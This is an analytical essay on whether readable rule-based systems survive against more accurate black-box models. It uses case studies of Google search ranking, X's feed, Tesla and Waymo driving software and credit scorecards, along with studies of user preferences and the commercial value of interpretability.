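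*Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, testified in an antitrust trial that the company had long believed people should build and understand its ranking systems. The policy changed in 2015, when Google introduced RankBrain, which helps interpret unfamiliar queries. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a year of work by a team that began with about five engineers and grew to dozens after Singhal approved a full launch.

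In one test of guessing which pages Google's search technology would rank on top, engineers were right 70% of the time and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. The test measured how well RankBrain predicted Google's ranking, not how much it improved that ranking. MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* reports that Google also said turning RankBrain off would harm users as much as forgetting to serve half of Wikipedia's pages, and called it the third most important signal in ranking.

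Singhal left in February 2016, and John Giannandrea, who had led Google's work on machine learning, replaced him. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* described the appointment as a sign that search was moving toward machine learning. But a year later, Google's Gary Illyes still said that machine learning would not take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017).

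Much of the ranking was still readable in 2025. In the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit from the same antitrust case, Nayak describes over 100 raw signals, such as how often people click on a page for a given query. Google groups them into a few top-level signals. Each has the form

T = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + … + wₖ log sₖ,

where each s is a raw signal and each w is its weight. This is an additive model. Nayak showed an internal window that lists every result's score on each top-level signal, so an engineer can compare two pages and see which signal put one above the other.

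Another Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, described this design in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Almost every signal apart from RankBrain and a later model, DeepRank, was "hand-crafted", which usually meant that engineers fitted a simple curve to data and chose its thresholds. Google built signals this way so that it would know what to fix if something broke. Kim contrasted this with Microsoft's more complex learned systems and called it a big advantage over Bing.

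Google needed to make such repairs quickly. Nayak recalled reports that its top result for a query about whether the Holocaust happened came from a Holocaust denier. He also described "content farms", websites full of worthless articles written to attract clicks, which forced engineers to develop new signals. Readability is more useful to a firm that has to correct one embarrassing answer without changing millions of others than it is in a chess engine.

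Google had a motive for emphasising handwork. Both calls took place while the court was considering whether to make Google share data with competitors. Google's lawyers took part in both, and both engineers stressed how easily a rival could use that data to copy their work. But Illyes had said much the same at a marketing conference in 2017.

Google also kept some of its readable structure while using a black-box model. Engineers could split DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and combining them with those signals improved the results. The parts still came from a neural network, but engineers could see how much each one contributed.

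The larger change has come from outside the ranking formula. Nayak said in 2025 that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up" and giving language models a larger role. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, reports that more than a billion people a month use AI Mode, which launched a year earlier and uses a language model to answer questions in conversation. Google's engineers may keep the ranking readable for years while a black-box model writes a growing share of what users see.

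### Social feeds

The social network X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. X wrote in the documentation that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (PPC Land, 2026). One such feature might be the number of times a user has replied to a given author in the past week. X now feeds a user's history into a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1, which learns what is relevant.

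For each post, the transformer estimates the probability of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply, a block and a report. The feed then ranks posts by

score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(reply) + … + w₁₅P(report),

with negative weights for reactions such as blocks and reports. X published this formula but not the weights. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has chances of 4% and 3%. If a reply counts the same as a like, the first post wins by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, the second wins by 0.34 to 0.20. The code alone does not settle which post a user sees.

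Publishing the 15 weights would settle that question but would not explain the probabilities. The published code for the transformer shows how it multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and the same code would run whether those numbers put more cat pictures or more political insults in the feed. X withheld both the numbers, which it obtained by training on users' behaviour, and the training data. Even if X released them, the feed would be no more readable than an open language model.

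X kept some readable rules around the transformer. Filters remove duplicates, spam, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the user has muted. Another rule lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. A reader can learn from this code which kinds of posts X filters out, but much less about how it orders the rest.

The release contained no performance benchmarks and no history of earlier versions, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gain was or how long the change took. X is also a weaker example than it first appears, because a neural network already ranked the posts when the company, then called Twitter, published an earlier version of its code in 2023. By 2026, X had dropped the readable set of inputs to its black-box model.

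### Driving

Self-driving cars traditionally used a chain of separate programs. One detected objects, another predicted how they would move, and a third planned the car's path. Engineers could find out which program had caused a mistake and fix it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company used this approach because it was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

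Tesla still switched to a single neural network in version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024. The network turned camera images into steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) recounts that it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Elluswamy explained that "codifying human values was really difficult". A rule might tell a car never to cross a solid line, but a human driver will cross one to get around a fallen branch, and will judge how much room to leave a cyclist on the other side. Nebot and Berrio Perez similarly argue that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare events and still not cover them all.

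In this argument's terms, Tesla's main problem was the generality gap. The company could write a good rule for any situation it foresaw, but its cars kept encountering situations it hadn't foreseen. A coding model could write such rules far faster than Tesla's engineers did, but it would still need to identify which situations to cover.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also gave up most of its specialised programs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company now relies on three large neural networks. One locates nearby objects quickly and precisely, another reasons about the whole scene, including signs such as a police officer's hand signals, and the third combines their findings and plans the car's movements. Waymo trains all three together, so it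 can use errors in the driving plan to correct the two networks that feed it, as in a single end-to-end system.

The division still allows engineers to test each part. If they know what objects were in a scene, they can check whether the first network found them all. A separate system also examines every path the car proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this check non-negotiable for driverless cars. Yet the checking system itself uses AI, and each of the three networks is a black box, so Waymo no longer has a system whose reasoning people can read.

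Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios adds that strict standards would favour Waymo over newer competitors. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Because this compares Waymo with people, it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the separate parts or the final check.

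The two companies also differ in who catches the software's mistakes. Most Teslas that use the software have a driver who must watch the road and take over when necessary. A Waymo taxi has nobody at the wheel, so Waymo needs much stronger evidence before releasing a new version. Tesla now runs a robotaxi service too, which it launched in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. If Tesla removes people from more of its cars, it may need more software components that it can test separately.

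### Credit scorecards

Lenders have been slower to change. A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as the length of their credit history and whether they have missed a payment, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. The points usually come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates p, the chance that the applicant will repay, from

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

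Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b determines how many points that fact is worth. Anyone with the card can add up the score by hand and see which items lost the applicant the most points.

Black-box models appear to be slightly more accurate than readable ones on some data. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of lending records in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015) and found several that predicted more accurately than logistic regression. They recommended random forests as the standard for new methods to beat. But Rudin's team entered a 2018 contest where the scoring company FICO asked for explanations of black-box models, and instead submitted a readable model for the same loans. They reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. Their model was more elaborate than a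 traditional scorecard, so lenders could perhaps have closed much of the accuracy gap without giving up readability.

If a wrong lending decision costs $10,000, as in the earlier example, a lender with 100,000 applications a year loses $1 million a year by making one more mistake per thousand. That money could pay several specialists to build and monitor a better model. If scorecards are even that much less accurate than opaque models, something other than accuracy must explain why lenders still use them.

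Part of the explanation is legal. Since the 1970s, American law has entitled rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. A lender with a scorecard can supply these almost automatically by listing the items on which the applicant lost the most points. The law makes switching to a black-box model harder but does not forbid it, because a lender can produce the reasons with a post-hoc explanation. Some online lenders that use machine learning do this.

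In mortgages, habit and coordination probably matter at least as much as any rule about giving reasons. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American home loans, required lenders to supply FICO scores from versions designed in the early 2000s or before. FICO had released newer versions that it described as more accurate. A rule about giving reasons cannot explain the delay in adopting them, because they came with reasons too. Lenders, investors and insurers had built their systems and prices around the old score, so a lender that preferred a different score still had to supply the old one to sell its loans.

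The argument's third premise, that a deployer can capture the gain by switching alone, was thus largely false for that part of the business. It was closer to true for lenders that kept their loans and could choose their own models, as many credit card companies do. Shared scores should therefore outlast the private scores that lenders use for their own decisions.

### What separates the cases

Three differences might explain why some of these systems lasted: how easily the owner can measure performance, how much damage an error does, and who has to approve a change.

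| System | How soon a gain shows | What one error costs | Who must accept a change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Within days, from test games | A lost game | The project's maintainers | A network replaced the readable evaluation |
| X's feed | Within days, from users' reactions | An unwelcome post | X | A network replaced the readable inputs |
| Tesla | After many miles of driving | A crash, if the driver fails to step in | Mainly Tesla, while a driver supervises | A single network replaced the rules |
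| Waymo | After many miles of driving | A crash | Waymo and the authorities that permit driverless cars | A few large networks, tested separately |
| Google's ranking | Within weeks, from ratings and experiments | A poor result, or occasionally a scandal | Google | Mostly readable in 2025, with black-box signals added |
| Credit scorecards | After a year or more, from defaults | Thousands of dollars | Lenders' own reviewers, regulators and loan buyers | Largely kept |

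Differences in how easily performance can be measured fit the cases at the two ends of the table. Stockfish's maintainers could detect a gain of 2 Elo points by having the engine play itself 100,000 times, so they could quickly settle which evaluation was stronger. A lender has to wait to see whether borrowers default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A new model's advantage can therefore stay in doubt for years, which favors keeping the old one. Google does not fit this pattern, because it can test a change on millions of searches and still kept most of its signals readable.

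The harm an error can do is only a limited guide to whether a field keeps its readable system. Both car companies moved to large neural networks even though driving mistakes can kill, because the old rules made mistakes too. When errors are serious, the system that makes fewer of them has the advantage. The readable system has it only if the two are about equally accurate or if people can use its readability to prevent further errors, as Google's engineers do when they repair a signal.

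The need for outside approval may be the strongest of the three protections. Stockfish's maintainers and X needed nobody's permission to switch, while a mortgage lender needed the agreement of buyers who had no reason to hurry. But outside approval does not always protect readable systems. Waymo has to satisfy the authorities, and it does so largely with test results and crash statistics, which a company could also provide for a black-box model. An approver protects readability only if it asks to see how the system works or is slow to accept anything new.

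Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since they tend to occur together. Lending, for example, has slow feedback, expensive errors and outside approval, so it would look the same if only one of them mattered. Google's ranking suggests another cause that isn't in the table, which is how often the owner has to fix a single fault quickly.

Famous replacements are not a fair sample, because switching systems can attract more coverage than keeping one. A company may tell investors that it has replaced its rules with a neural network, but a payroll department doesn't announce that it is keeping its rules for another year. Suppose 100 fields had a readable system and a stronger opaque rival, and 20 of them switched. If journalists wrote about 15 of the switches but only 4 of the 80 fields that kept their systems, a reader would find that 15 of 19 known cases, or 79%, had ended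 in replacement, when the true figure was 20%.

The sample is also biased in the other direction, because some of the surviving systems may not last much longer. In 2021, Stockfish was a hybrid that still contained all of its readable evaluation, which its developers later removed. Google's ranking may be at a similar stage now.

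## Whether users give up accuracy for transparency

X's users and Tesla's drivers never had a choice between a readable system and an opaque one, so those cases are weak evidence of which they would have preferred. User preferences matter to the argument's fourth premise, that transparency brings no advantage large enough to make up for worse performance. If patients, borrowers or employees trust a readable system more, a deployer that switches back to a black-box model could lose their business or cooperation, even if the new model is more accurate.

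To test whether users give up accuracy for transparency, most researchers have asked people. They usually ask about "explainable" AI, meaning AI whose decisions people can understand. This term is broader than "transparent artifact", because a black-box model with a convincing post-hoc explanation might seem to qualify.

### When an explanation costs nothing

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a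 person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons then gave average ratings of about 3.7.

In a fourth study, 84 people rated different versions of the same five situations, such as allocating vaccines or standby seats on a flight. Raising the stakes added 0.85 points to the rating, and making the resource scarce added 0.49. In a fifth group, 261 people rated AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

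People clearly like explanations, but none of these questions required them to give anything up for them. Someone who wants both accuracy and an explanation can answer 5.

### When people have to choose

In the last two studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, Nussberger and colleagues had participants choose on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though they had valued explanations most in those circumstances.

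The preference for accuracy was slight, however. On a scale where zero meant indifference, the averages were −0.36 and −0.32, about a quarter of a standard deviation from zero. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly four in ten favored explainability. The question was also unlike any that a deployer faces, since one end of the slider was a system that is never right. The researchers add that defining accuracy as making fewer "mistakes" may have made it sound more attractive.

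van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. In February 2019, they assembled two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. Over five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on three systems for each. One system explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the last beat the expert but gave none.

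| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

This pattern seems to reflect what jurors thought someone could do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use one to improve the next application, but a patient who gets a kidney has less use for one. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Outside medicine, jurors also worried more about biased data. High stakes cannot explain the pattern, because a criminal justice decision can also change a person's life.

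The kidney votes show that a stated preference can be a poor guide to what people choose. Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, but only three jurors voted for a system that offered one, so at least ten of the thirteen chose the system that explained nothing. The comparison between fields is less reliable, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems.

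If the pattern is real, it favors artifacts, because the jurors would be asking for transparency mainly where it reduces accuracy only slightly. Rudin argues that simple models can match the accuracy of complicated ones in criminal justice, whereas neural networks are more accurate on medical images.

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries on medicine. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) showed 1,027 adults twelve sets of three hypothetical hospital systems and asked them to pick one from each set or reject all three. The systems differed in six attributes, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered to respondents.

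| Attribute | Least and most popular options | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The system is responsible, or a physician is | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None, or as good as a physician's | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Not tested for bias, or tested | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician, or significantly better | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Treatment planning, or diagnosis | 3.0% |
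| Severity of disease | Mild and severe, or mild only | 1.5% |

Danish respondents gave explanation four times the weight of performance, but every system they were offered performed at least as well as a physician. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the result. The Danes who favored explanation gave up only performance beyond a physician's, while jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system worse than a human expert. A readable system may therefore lose few patients to a better black box if it matches a physician, but many if it does not.

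The researchers' scores for each option also show how much the quality of an explanation matters. Providing an explanation worse than a physician's, instead of none, raised a system's score by 0.57, about as much as improving its performance from equal to significantly better. Matching the physician's explanation added another 1.38. Putting a physician in charge, which a hospital can do with a black-box model, added 3.80.

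### Choosing on behalf of a deployer

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose an AI system as if they were deploying it, because patients and applicants rarely choose the system that assesses them. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85% and an opaque one with 95%. Each participant chose for one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

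The average and spread of the answers imply that about a third of participants chose each system, so about a third accepted five times as many errors in return for full transparency. People choosing for medicine favoured accuracy more, with odds about 1.9 times those for hiring or credit. Among participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the study's fitted model estimates that about 41% would choose the opaque system for medicine and 27% for hiring.

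Hunsicker and colleagues expected that people would favour accuracy more if a system was described as wrong in 5% of cases instead of right in 95%. The wording made no significant difference to people's choices. But those who saw the accuracy figures rated their chosen system as more competent and trusted it slightly more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. A deployer that relies on trust ratings could therefore mistake the effect of more favourable wording for a preference between systems.

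Participants received a flat fee, so errors cost them nothing. A lender that loses $10,000 on each wrong decision would lose an average of $2,000 more per application with the transparent system. Few lenders would choose it, as a third of participants did. The researchers also told some participants that they would have to justify their choice. This appeared to increase the preference for accuracy, but the effect was not stable when the researchers excluded people who had missed the instruction.

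### Whether chatbots have changed the answers

The juries, the Danish survey and the work of Nussberger and colleagues all predate mass use of chatbots, which began with ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of over 4,000 British adults from that month. The institutes repeated the survey two years later with 3,513 adults. NatCen, which carried out the second survey, reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that 40% of them had used a language model such as ChatGPT.

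Opinion on explanations had barely moved. *How do people feel about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports that 62% of the public say an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% consider accuracy more important. Many of the 62% want humans to make the decisions as well as explain them. The institute puts this group at 37% of the public, and NatCen puts it at 31%. They would presumably object to a readable program as well. That leaves between a quarter and a third of the public who would let a computer decide but always want the decision explained.

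The survey's wording may have encouraged such answers. It included a warning that an explanation "may not always be possible" but no figure for the accuracy people might lose. Among people under 35, the most common answer was that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy. Two in five adults had used a chatbot whose reasoning nobody can read. This is weak evidence that they don't care about transparency, because no program with readable reasoning could have held the same conversation.

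### The "lethal prejudice" dispute

Some philosophers think it is wrong to prefer readable systems in medicine, even if patients and doctors both do. Alex John London argued in 2019 that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium largely without knowing how it works. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. If a less accurate system misses more disease, some patients will suffer or die for the sake of an explanation. London allows an exception if there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the errors.

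Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a system's accuracy does not by itself determine a patient's health, because a doctor usually decides how to use the system and may ignore or misread it. Even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, a designer who wants doctors to use the system has reason to accommodate that preference. They also cite Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often unnecessary.

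A simple model shows what this reply needs. Let h be the chance that a doctor is right alone, a the chance that the system is right, and u the share of cases in which the doctor follows it. If the doctor follows the system equally often whether it is right or wrong, the chance that the final decision is right is

h + u(a − h).

Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time, a black-box model 95% and a readable system 92%. If doctors follow the black box in half of cases and the readable system in 80%, their final decisions are right 90% of the time with the black box and 90.6% with the readable system. If they follow both equally often, the black box does better. If the system acts without a doctor, only its accuracy matters, so users' greater willingness to follow a readable system does not help one that works unsupervised, like the email program.

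The readable system could also win if doctors could see when its reasoning had gone wrong and overruled it mainly in those cases. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that a hospital could get the same benefit by adding post-hoc explanations to a black box. For example, software can highlight the part of a breast scan that most influenced the model, but a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis learns little from this about why the model might be right.

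Both sides are open to evidence. London would accept a readable system that demonstrably helped patients, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes. They disagree mainly about whether people follow readable systems more often or overrule them more wisely.

### What people do with readable systems

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. More accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to £5. Everyone could use the same additive model and knew its average error, but only some saw curves showing how temperature, time of day and other inputs affected its predictions. Among the 180 who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves did so, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that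 could easily be due to chance.

Even if that difference is real, it would justify very little loss of accuracy. In the medical example, the doctor is right 85% of the time and the black box 95%. If doctors followed the two systems at the rates in this experiment, the readable one would have to be right 94.4% of the time to help as much as the black box. But the experiment was about bicycle hire, an easy subject for amateurs, and doctors may respond differently.

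Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, whether or not they had seen how it worked. People who had seen the curves made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles against 116, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably.

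The best evidence from real work suggests that people second-guess interpretable algorithms more than black-box ones. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they received advice from a readable formula, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received advice from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

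The two algorithms performed about equally well, but employees accepted the opaque one's advice more often. In interviews, they described inventing explanations for the readable formula's surprising numbers and then overruling it. This "overconfident troubleshooting" led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. In the medical example's terms, u was lower for the readable system, and employees did not overrule it wisely.

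The experiment did not isolate the effect of readability, because employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. The researchers attribute its acceptance to its opacity combined with those colleagues' involvement. A firm could also involve employees in building an artifact, or let the artifact make routine decisions unsupervised so that employees could not make those decisions worse by overruling it.

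Users who follow a system more often do not always make better decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which rule-based and example-based explanations led people to rely on an AI's predictions even when those were wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their performance. Bell and colleagues found that people often misread decision trees, which suggests one reason why seeing a model's workings may not help people catch its errors.

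Transparency may still make work more pleasant. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight specialists who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their enjoyment at 9.0 with a transparent AI aid and 7.0 with a black-box one. Because the work is repetitive, people may keep using a tool they enjoy for longer. However, eight people are too few to show how much accuracy an employer would give up for that.

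A deployer can also earn trust with a black-box model, for example by letting employees adjust its output or making a physician responsible for the decision. In NatCen's survey, 65% of adults said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, slightly more than the 61% who wanted information about how it decides. Readability may matter more to the official hearing the appeal, who could then correct the faulty rule as well as reverse the decision.

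## Whether transparency earns money for the firm that offers it

A hospital or a bank might pay extra for a transparent system even if its patients or borrowers don't care how it works, because its staff have to find mistakes, satisfy regulators and sometimes defend decisions in court. If a transparent system makes that work cheaper, the saving could outweigh some lost accuracy, and the argument's fourth premise would fail for that deployer.

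### Anthropic's prediction

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected customers to pay for explanations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value an explanation for each decision. He meant this partly as a challenge to competitors, and told those who disliked the idea to do more of the research themselves.

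Amodei argued that AI's opacity keeps it out of many financial and safety-critical jobs, because nobody can put firm limits on its mistakes. When he wrote this, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" in one of its mid-sized models. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to an idea people can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found 3% at most. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

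As of December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to sell any product that explains a model's decisions to customers. The closest may be the one announced that October in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), which gives customers a log of what their AI agents did. The log could show that a lending agent opened an applicant's file, looked up a credit record and recommended refusing the loan, but not why the agent weighed the facts as it did.

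Another product suggests that some large customers wanted control over their data more urgently than explanations. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic worked with over 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, where Amodei might have expected high demand for explanations. The resulting product lets them keep their data in storage they control while still detecting misuse. This is only weak evidence about demand, because customers may also have wanted explanations that Anthropic could not yet supply.

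Anthropic's interpretability research continues, but mostly for its own use. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

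Anthropic has prospered for other reasons. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a documentary, reports that the company had recently overtaken every other AI company in revenue, and that Amodei called the quality of its models the key to competition. In February, he had told an interviewer that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Amodei's prediction may still come true, but the company's growth so far is not evidence for it.

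### Where the savings could come from

Readability could save money by helping engineers find faults sooner. If a fault affects k cases a day and each costs L, finding it D days earlier saves

k × L × D.

Suppose a bad rule misdirects 50 of the email company's messages a day, at a cost of 17 cents each. Finding it ten days earlier saves $85. If a bad rule causes a lender to make five wrong decisions a day, at a cost of $10,000 each, finding it ten days earlier saves $500,000. Catching two such faults a year that much earlier would cover the cost of an accuracy gap of one decision per thousand at a lender with 100,000 applications a year.

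Easier repair is the best-supported benefit of transparency, since Google's engineers kept hand-built ranking signals largely so that they could fix them. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports Anthropic's suggestion that interpretable models could greatly reduce the long-term cost of debugging and auditing. It also quotes the researcher Sayash Kapoor, who considers interpretability only one tool among many and "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

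Engineers are also getting better at finding faults in opaque models. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that makes inspection tools, had traced a language model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the general improvements from training. It could do this because Ai2 makes its training process fully open. A bank that rents a closed model has no such access, so an artifact has a greater advantage for that bank than for a firm that trains its own network.

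Readability might also speed up approval, but the yearly losses from using a less accurate model can outgrow the one-time gain from starting earlier. Suppose a readable scoring model would save a lender $1 million a year and an opaque one $2 million, and that reviewers approve the readable one six months sooner. The lender gains $500,000 from the early start. Once the opaque model could have gone live, keeping the readable one costs the lender $1 million a year in lost savings, which cancels the gain in six months. Readability may not speed up approval at all if the approver relies mainly on test results, as the authorities that oversee Waymo do.

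Some customers also have to justify their decisions. Amodei's example was mortgage lending, where he called opacity "literally a legal blocker" because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. That overstates the obstacle for many models, since some online lenders already produce the required reasons with post-hoc explanations. His case is stronger for language models, because it is much harder to identify which facts influenced a model that read a whole loan file than one that received thirty numbers.

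But lenders already have readable scorecards, and the demand for explanations has partly kept opaque models out of this market. Amodei was proposing to bring one in. If Anthropic had succeeded, it would have made money from transparency and also made it easier for lenders to abandon their scorecards.

The last possible saving is on insurance and lawsuits. An insurer charges for the losses it expects, plus a margin for not knowing how large they could be. Suppose it expects losses of $1 million a year from a lender's mistakes and adds 50% if the lender's model is opaque, but only 30% if the insurer's experts can read its rules. A readable model would then save the lender $200,000 a year, enough to cover one extra wrong decision per five thousand at the lender above. An insurer that set its price only from past claims would not give this discount.

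Readable rules could help either side in court. A lender could show that its rules never used an applicant's sex. But if a rule treated women worse, a plaintiff's lawyer could point to it and ask why the lender hadn't fixed it. A firm that suspects its rules are bad might therefore prefer a system that nobody can read.

### Copying and secrecy

A readable model can also be hard to sell, because a customer who has seen the rules may not need to pay for them again. Rudin's example is the rearrest score COMPAS, whose maker can charge for it because the formula is secret. If courts used the three simple rules that predict equally well, a clerk could apply them by hand and the company would have nothing to sell. Rudin argues that companies can profit from a model because it is complicated and proprietary, while other people are harmed by its mistakes. The company loses nothing if an error in the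 inputs leads to a longer prison sentence.

A vendor that spends $200,000 designing and testing a set of rules for 50 hospitals has to charge each one $4,000 to recover its costs. If only five hospitals buy the rules before they spread freely, it has to charge those five $40,000 each. Copyright generally protects the text of a program but not the method it carries out, so another company could write its own version.

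A firm can keep a model secret without making it opaque, however. Google's engineers could read most of its ranking signals while its competitors could not. A lender can likewise show its scorecard to its regulator without showing it to other lenders. Copying is therefore mainly a problem for vendors that sell artifacts, and much less of one for deployers that build their own. The email company, for example, doesn't need to recover the cost of its program by selling it to others.

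Vendors could also charge for upkeep. Anyone may write a program that applies the public tax rules, but people buy tax software every year because the rules change and they want someone else to check the new version. An artifact for a stable task gives its maker less to sell after the first year. And if a coding model can produce a good set of rules in an afternoon, few customers will pay much for a vendor's, though they may still pay for the test cases and the human review.

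A competitor can also copy a black-box model by training its own model on the black box's answers. But that takes many queries, and the owner may notice them and cut the competitor off, whereas copying a transparent model's three rules takes no queries.

### What interpretability companies sell

Investors have put large sums into interpretability, mostly to inspect opaque models. Goodfire raised $50 million within a year of its founding, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. It later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

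Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers adjust features inside a model to change its output. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes Goodfire's tools as additions to existing AI models. A newer product, Silico, is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* promises these companies that they will be able to see what drives each prediction, find failures before customers do, and correct them. The finished model is still a neural network, and the people affected by its decisions receive no explanation they can read.

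Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute (a biology research centre) as partners. It says it halved the rate at which one language model invented facts. These are the company's own claims, and its funding announcement gives no revenue figures, so it is unclear how much anyone pays for the tools.

One of Goodfire's projects is closer to design-time use. The company says it examined a biological model built by Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs) for Alzheimer's disease. If the biomarkers hold up, a laboratory could use them in a short, readable test that runs without the network. Inspection tools could then help people build artifacts as well as make black-box models easier to keep.

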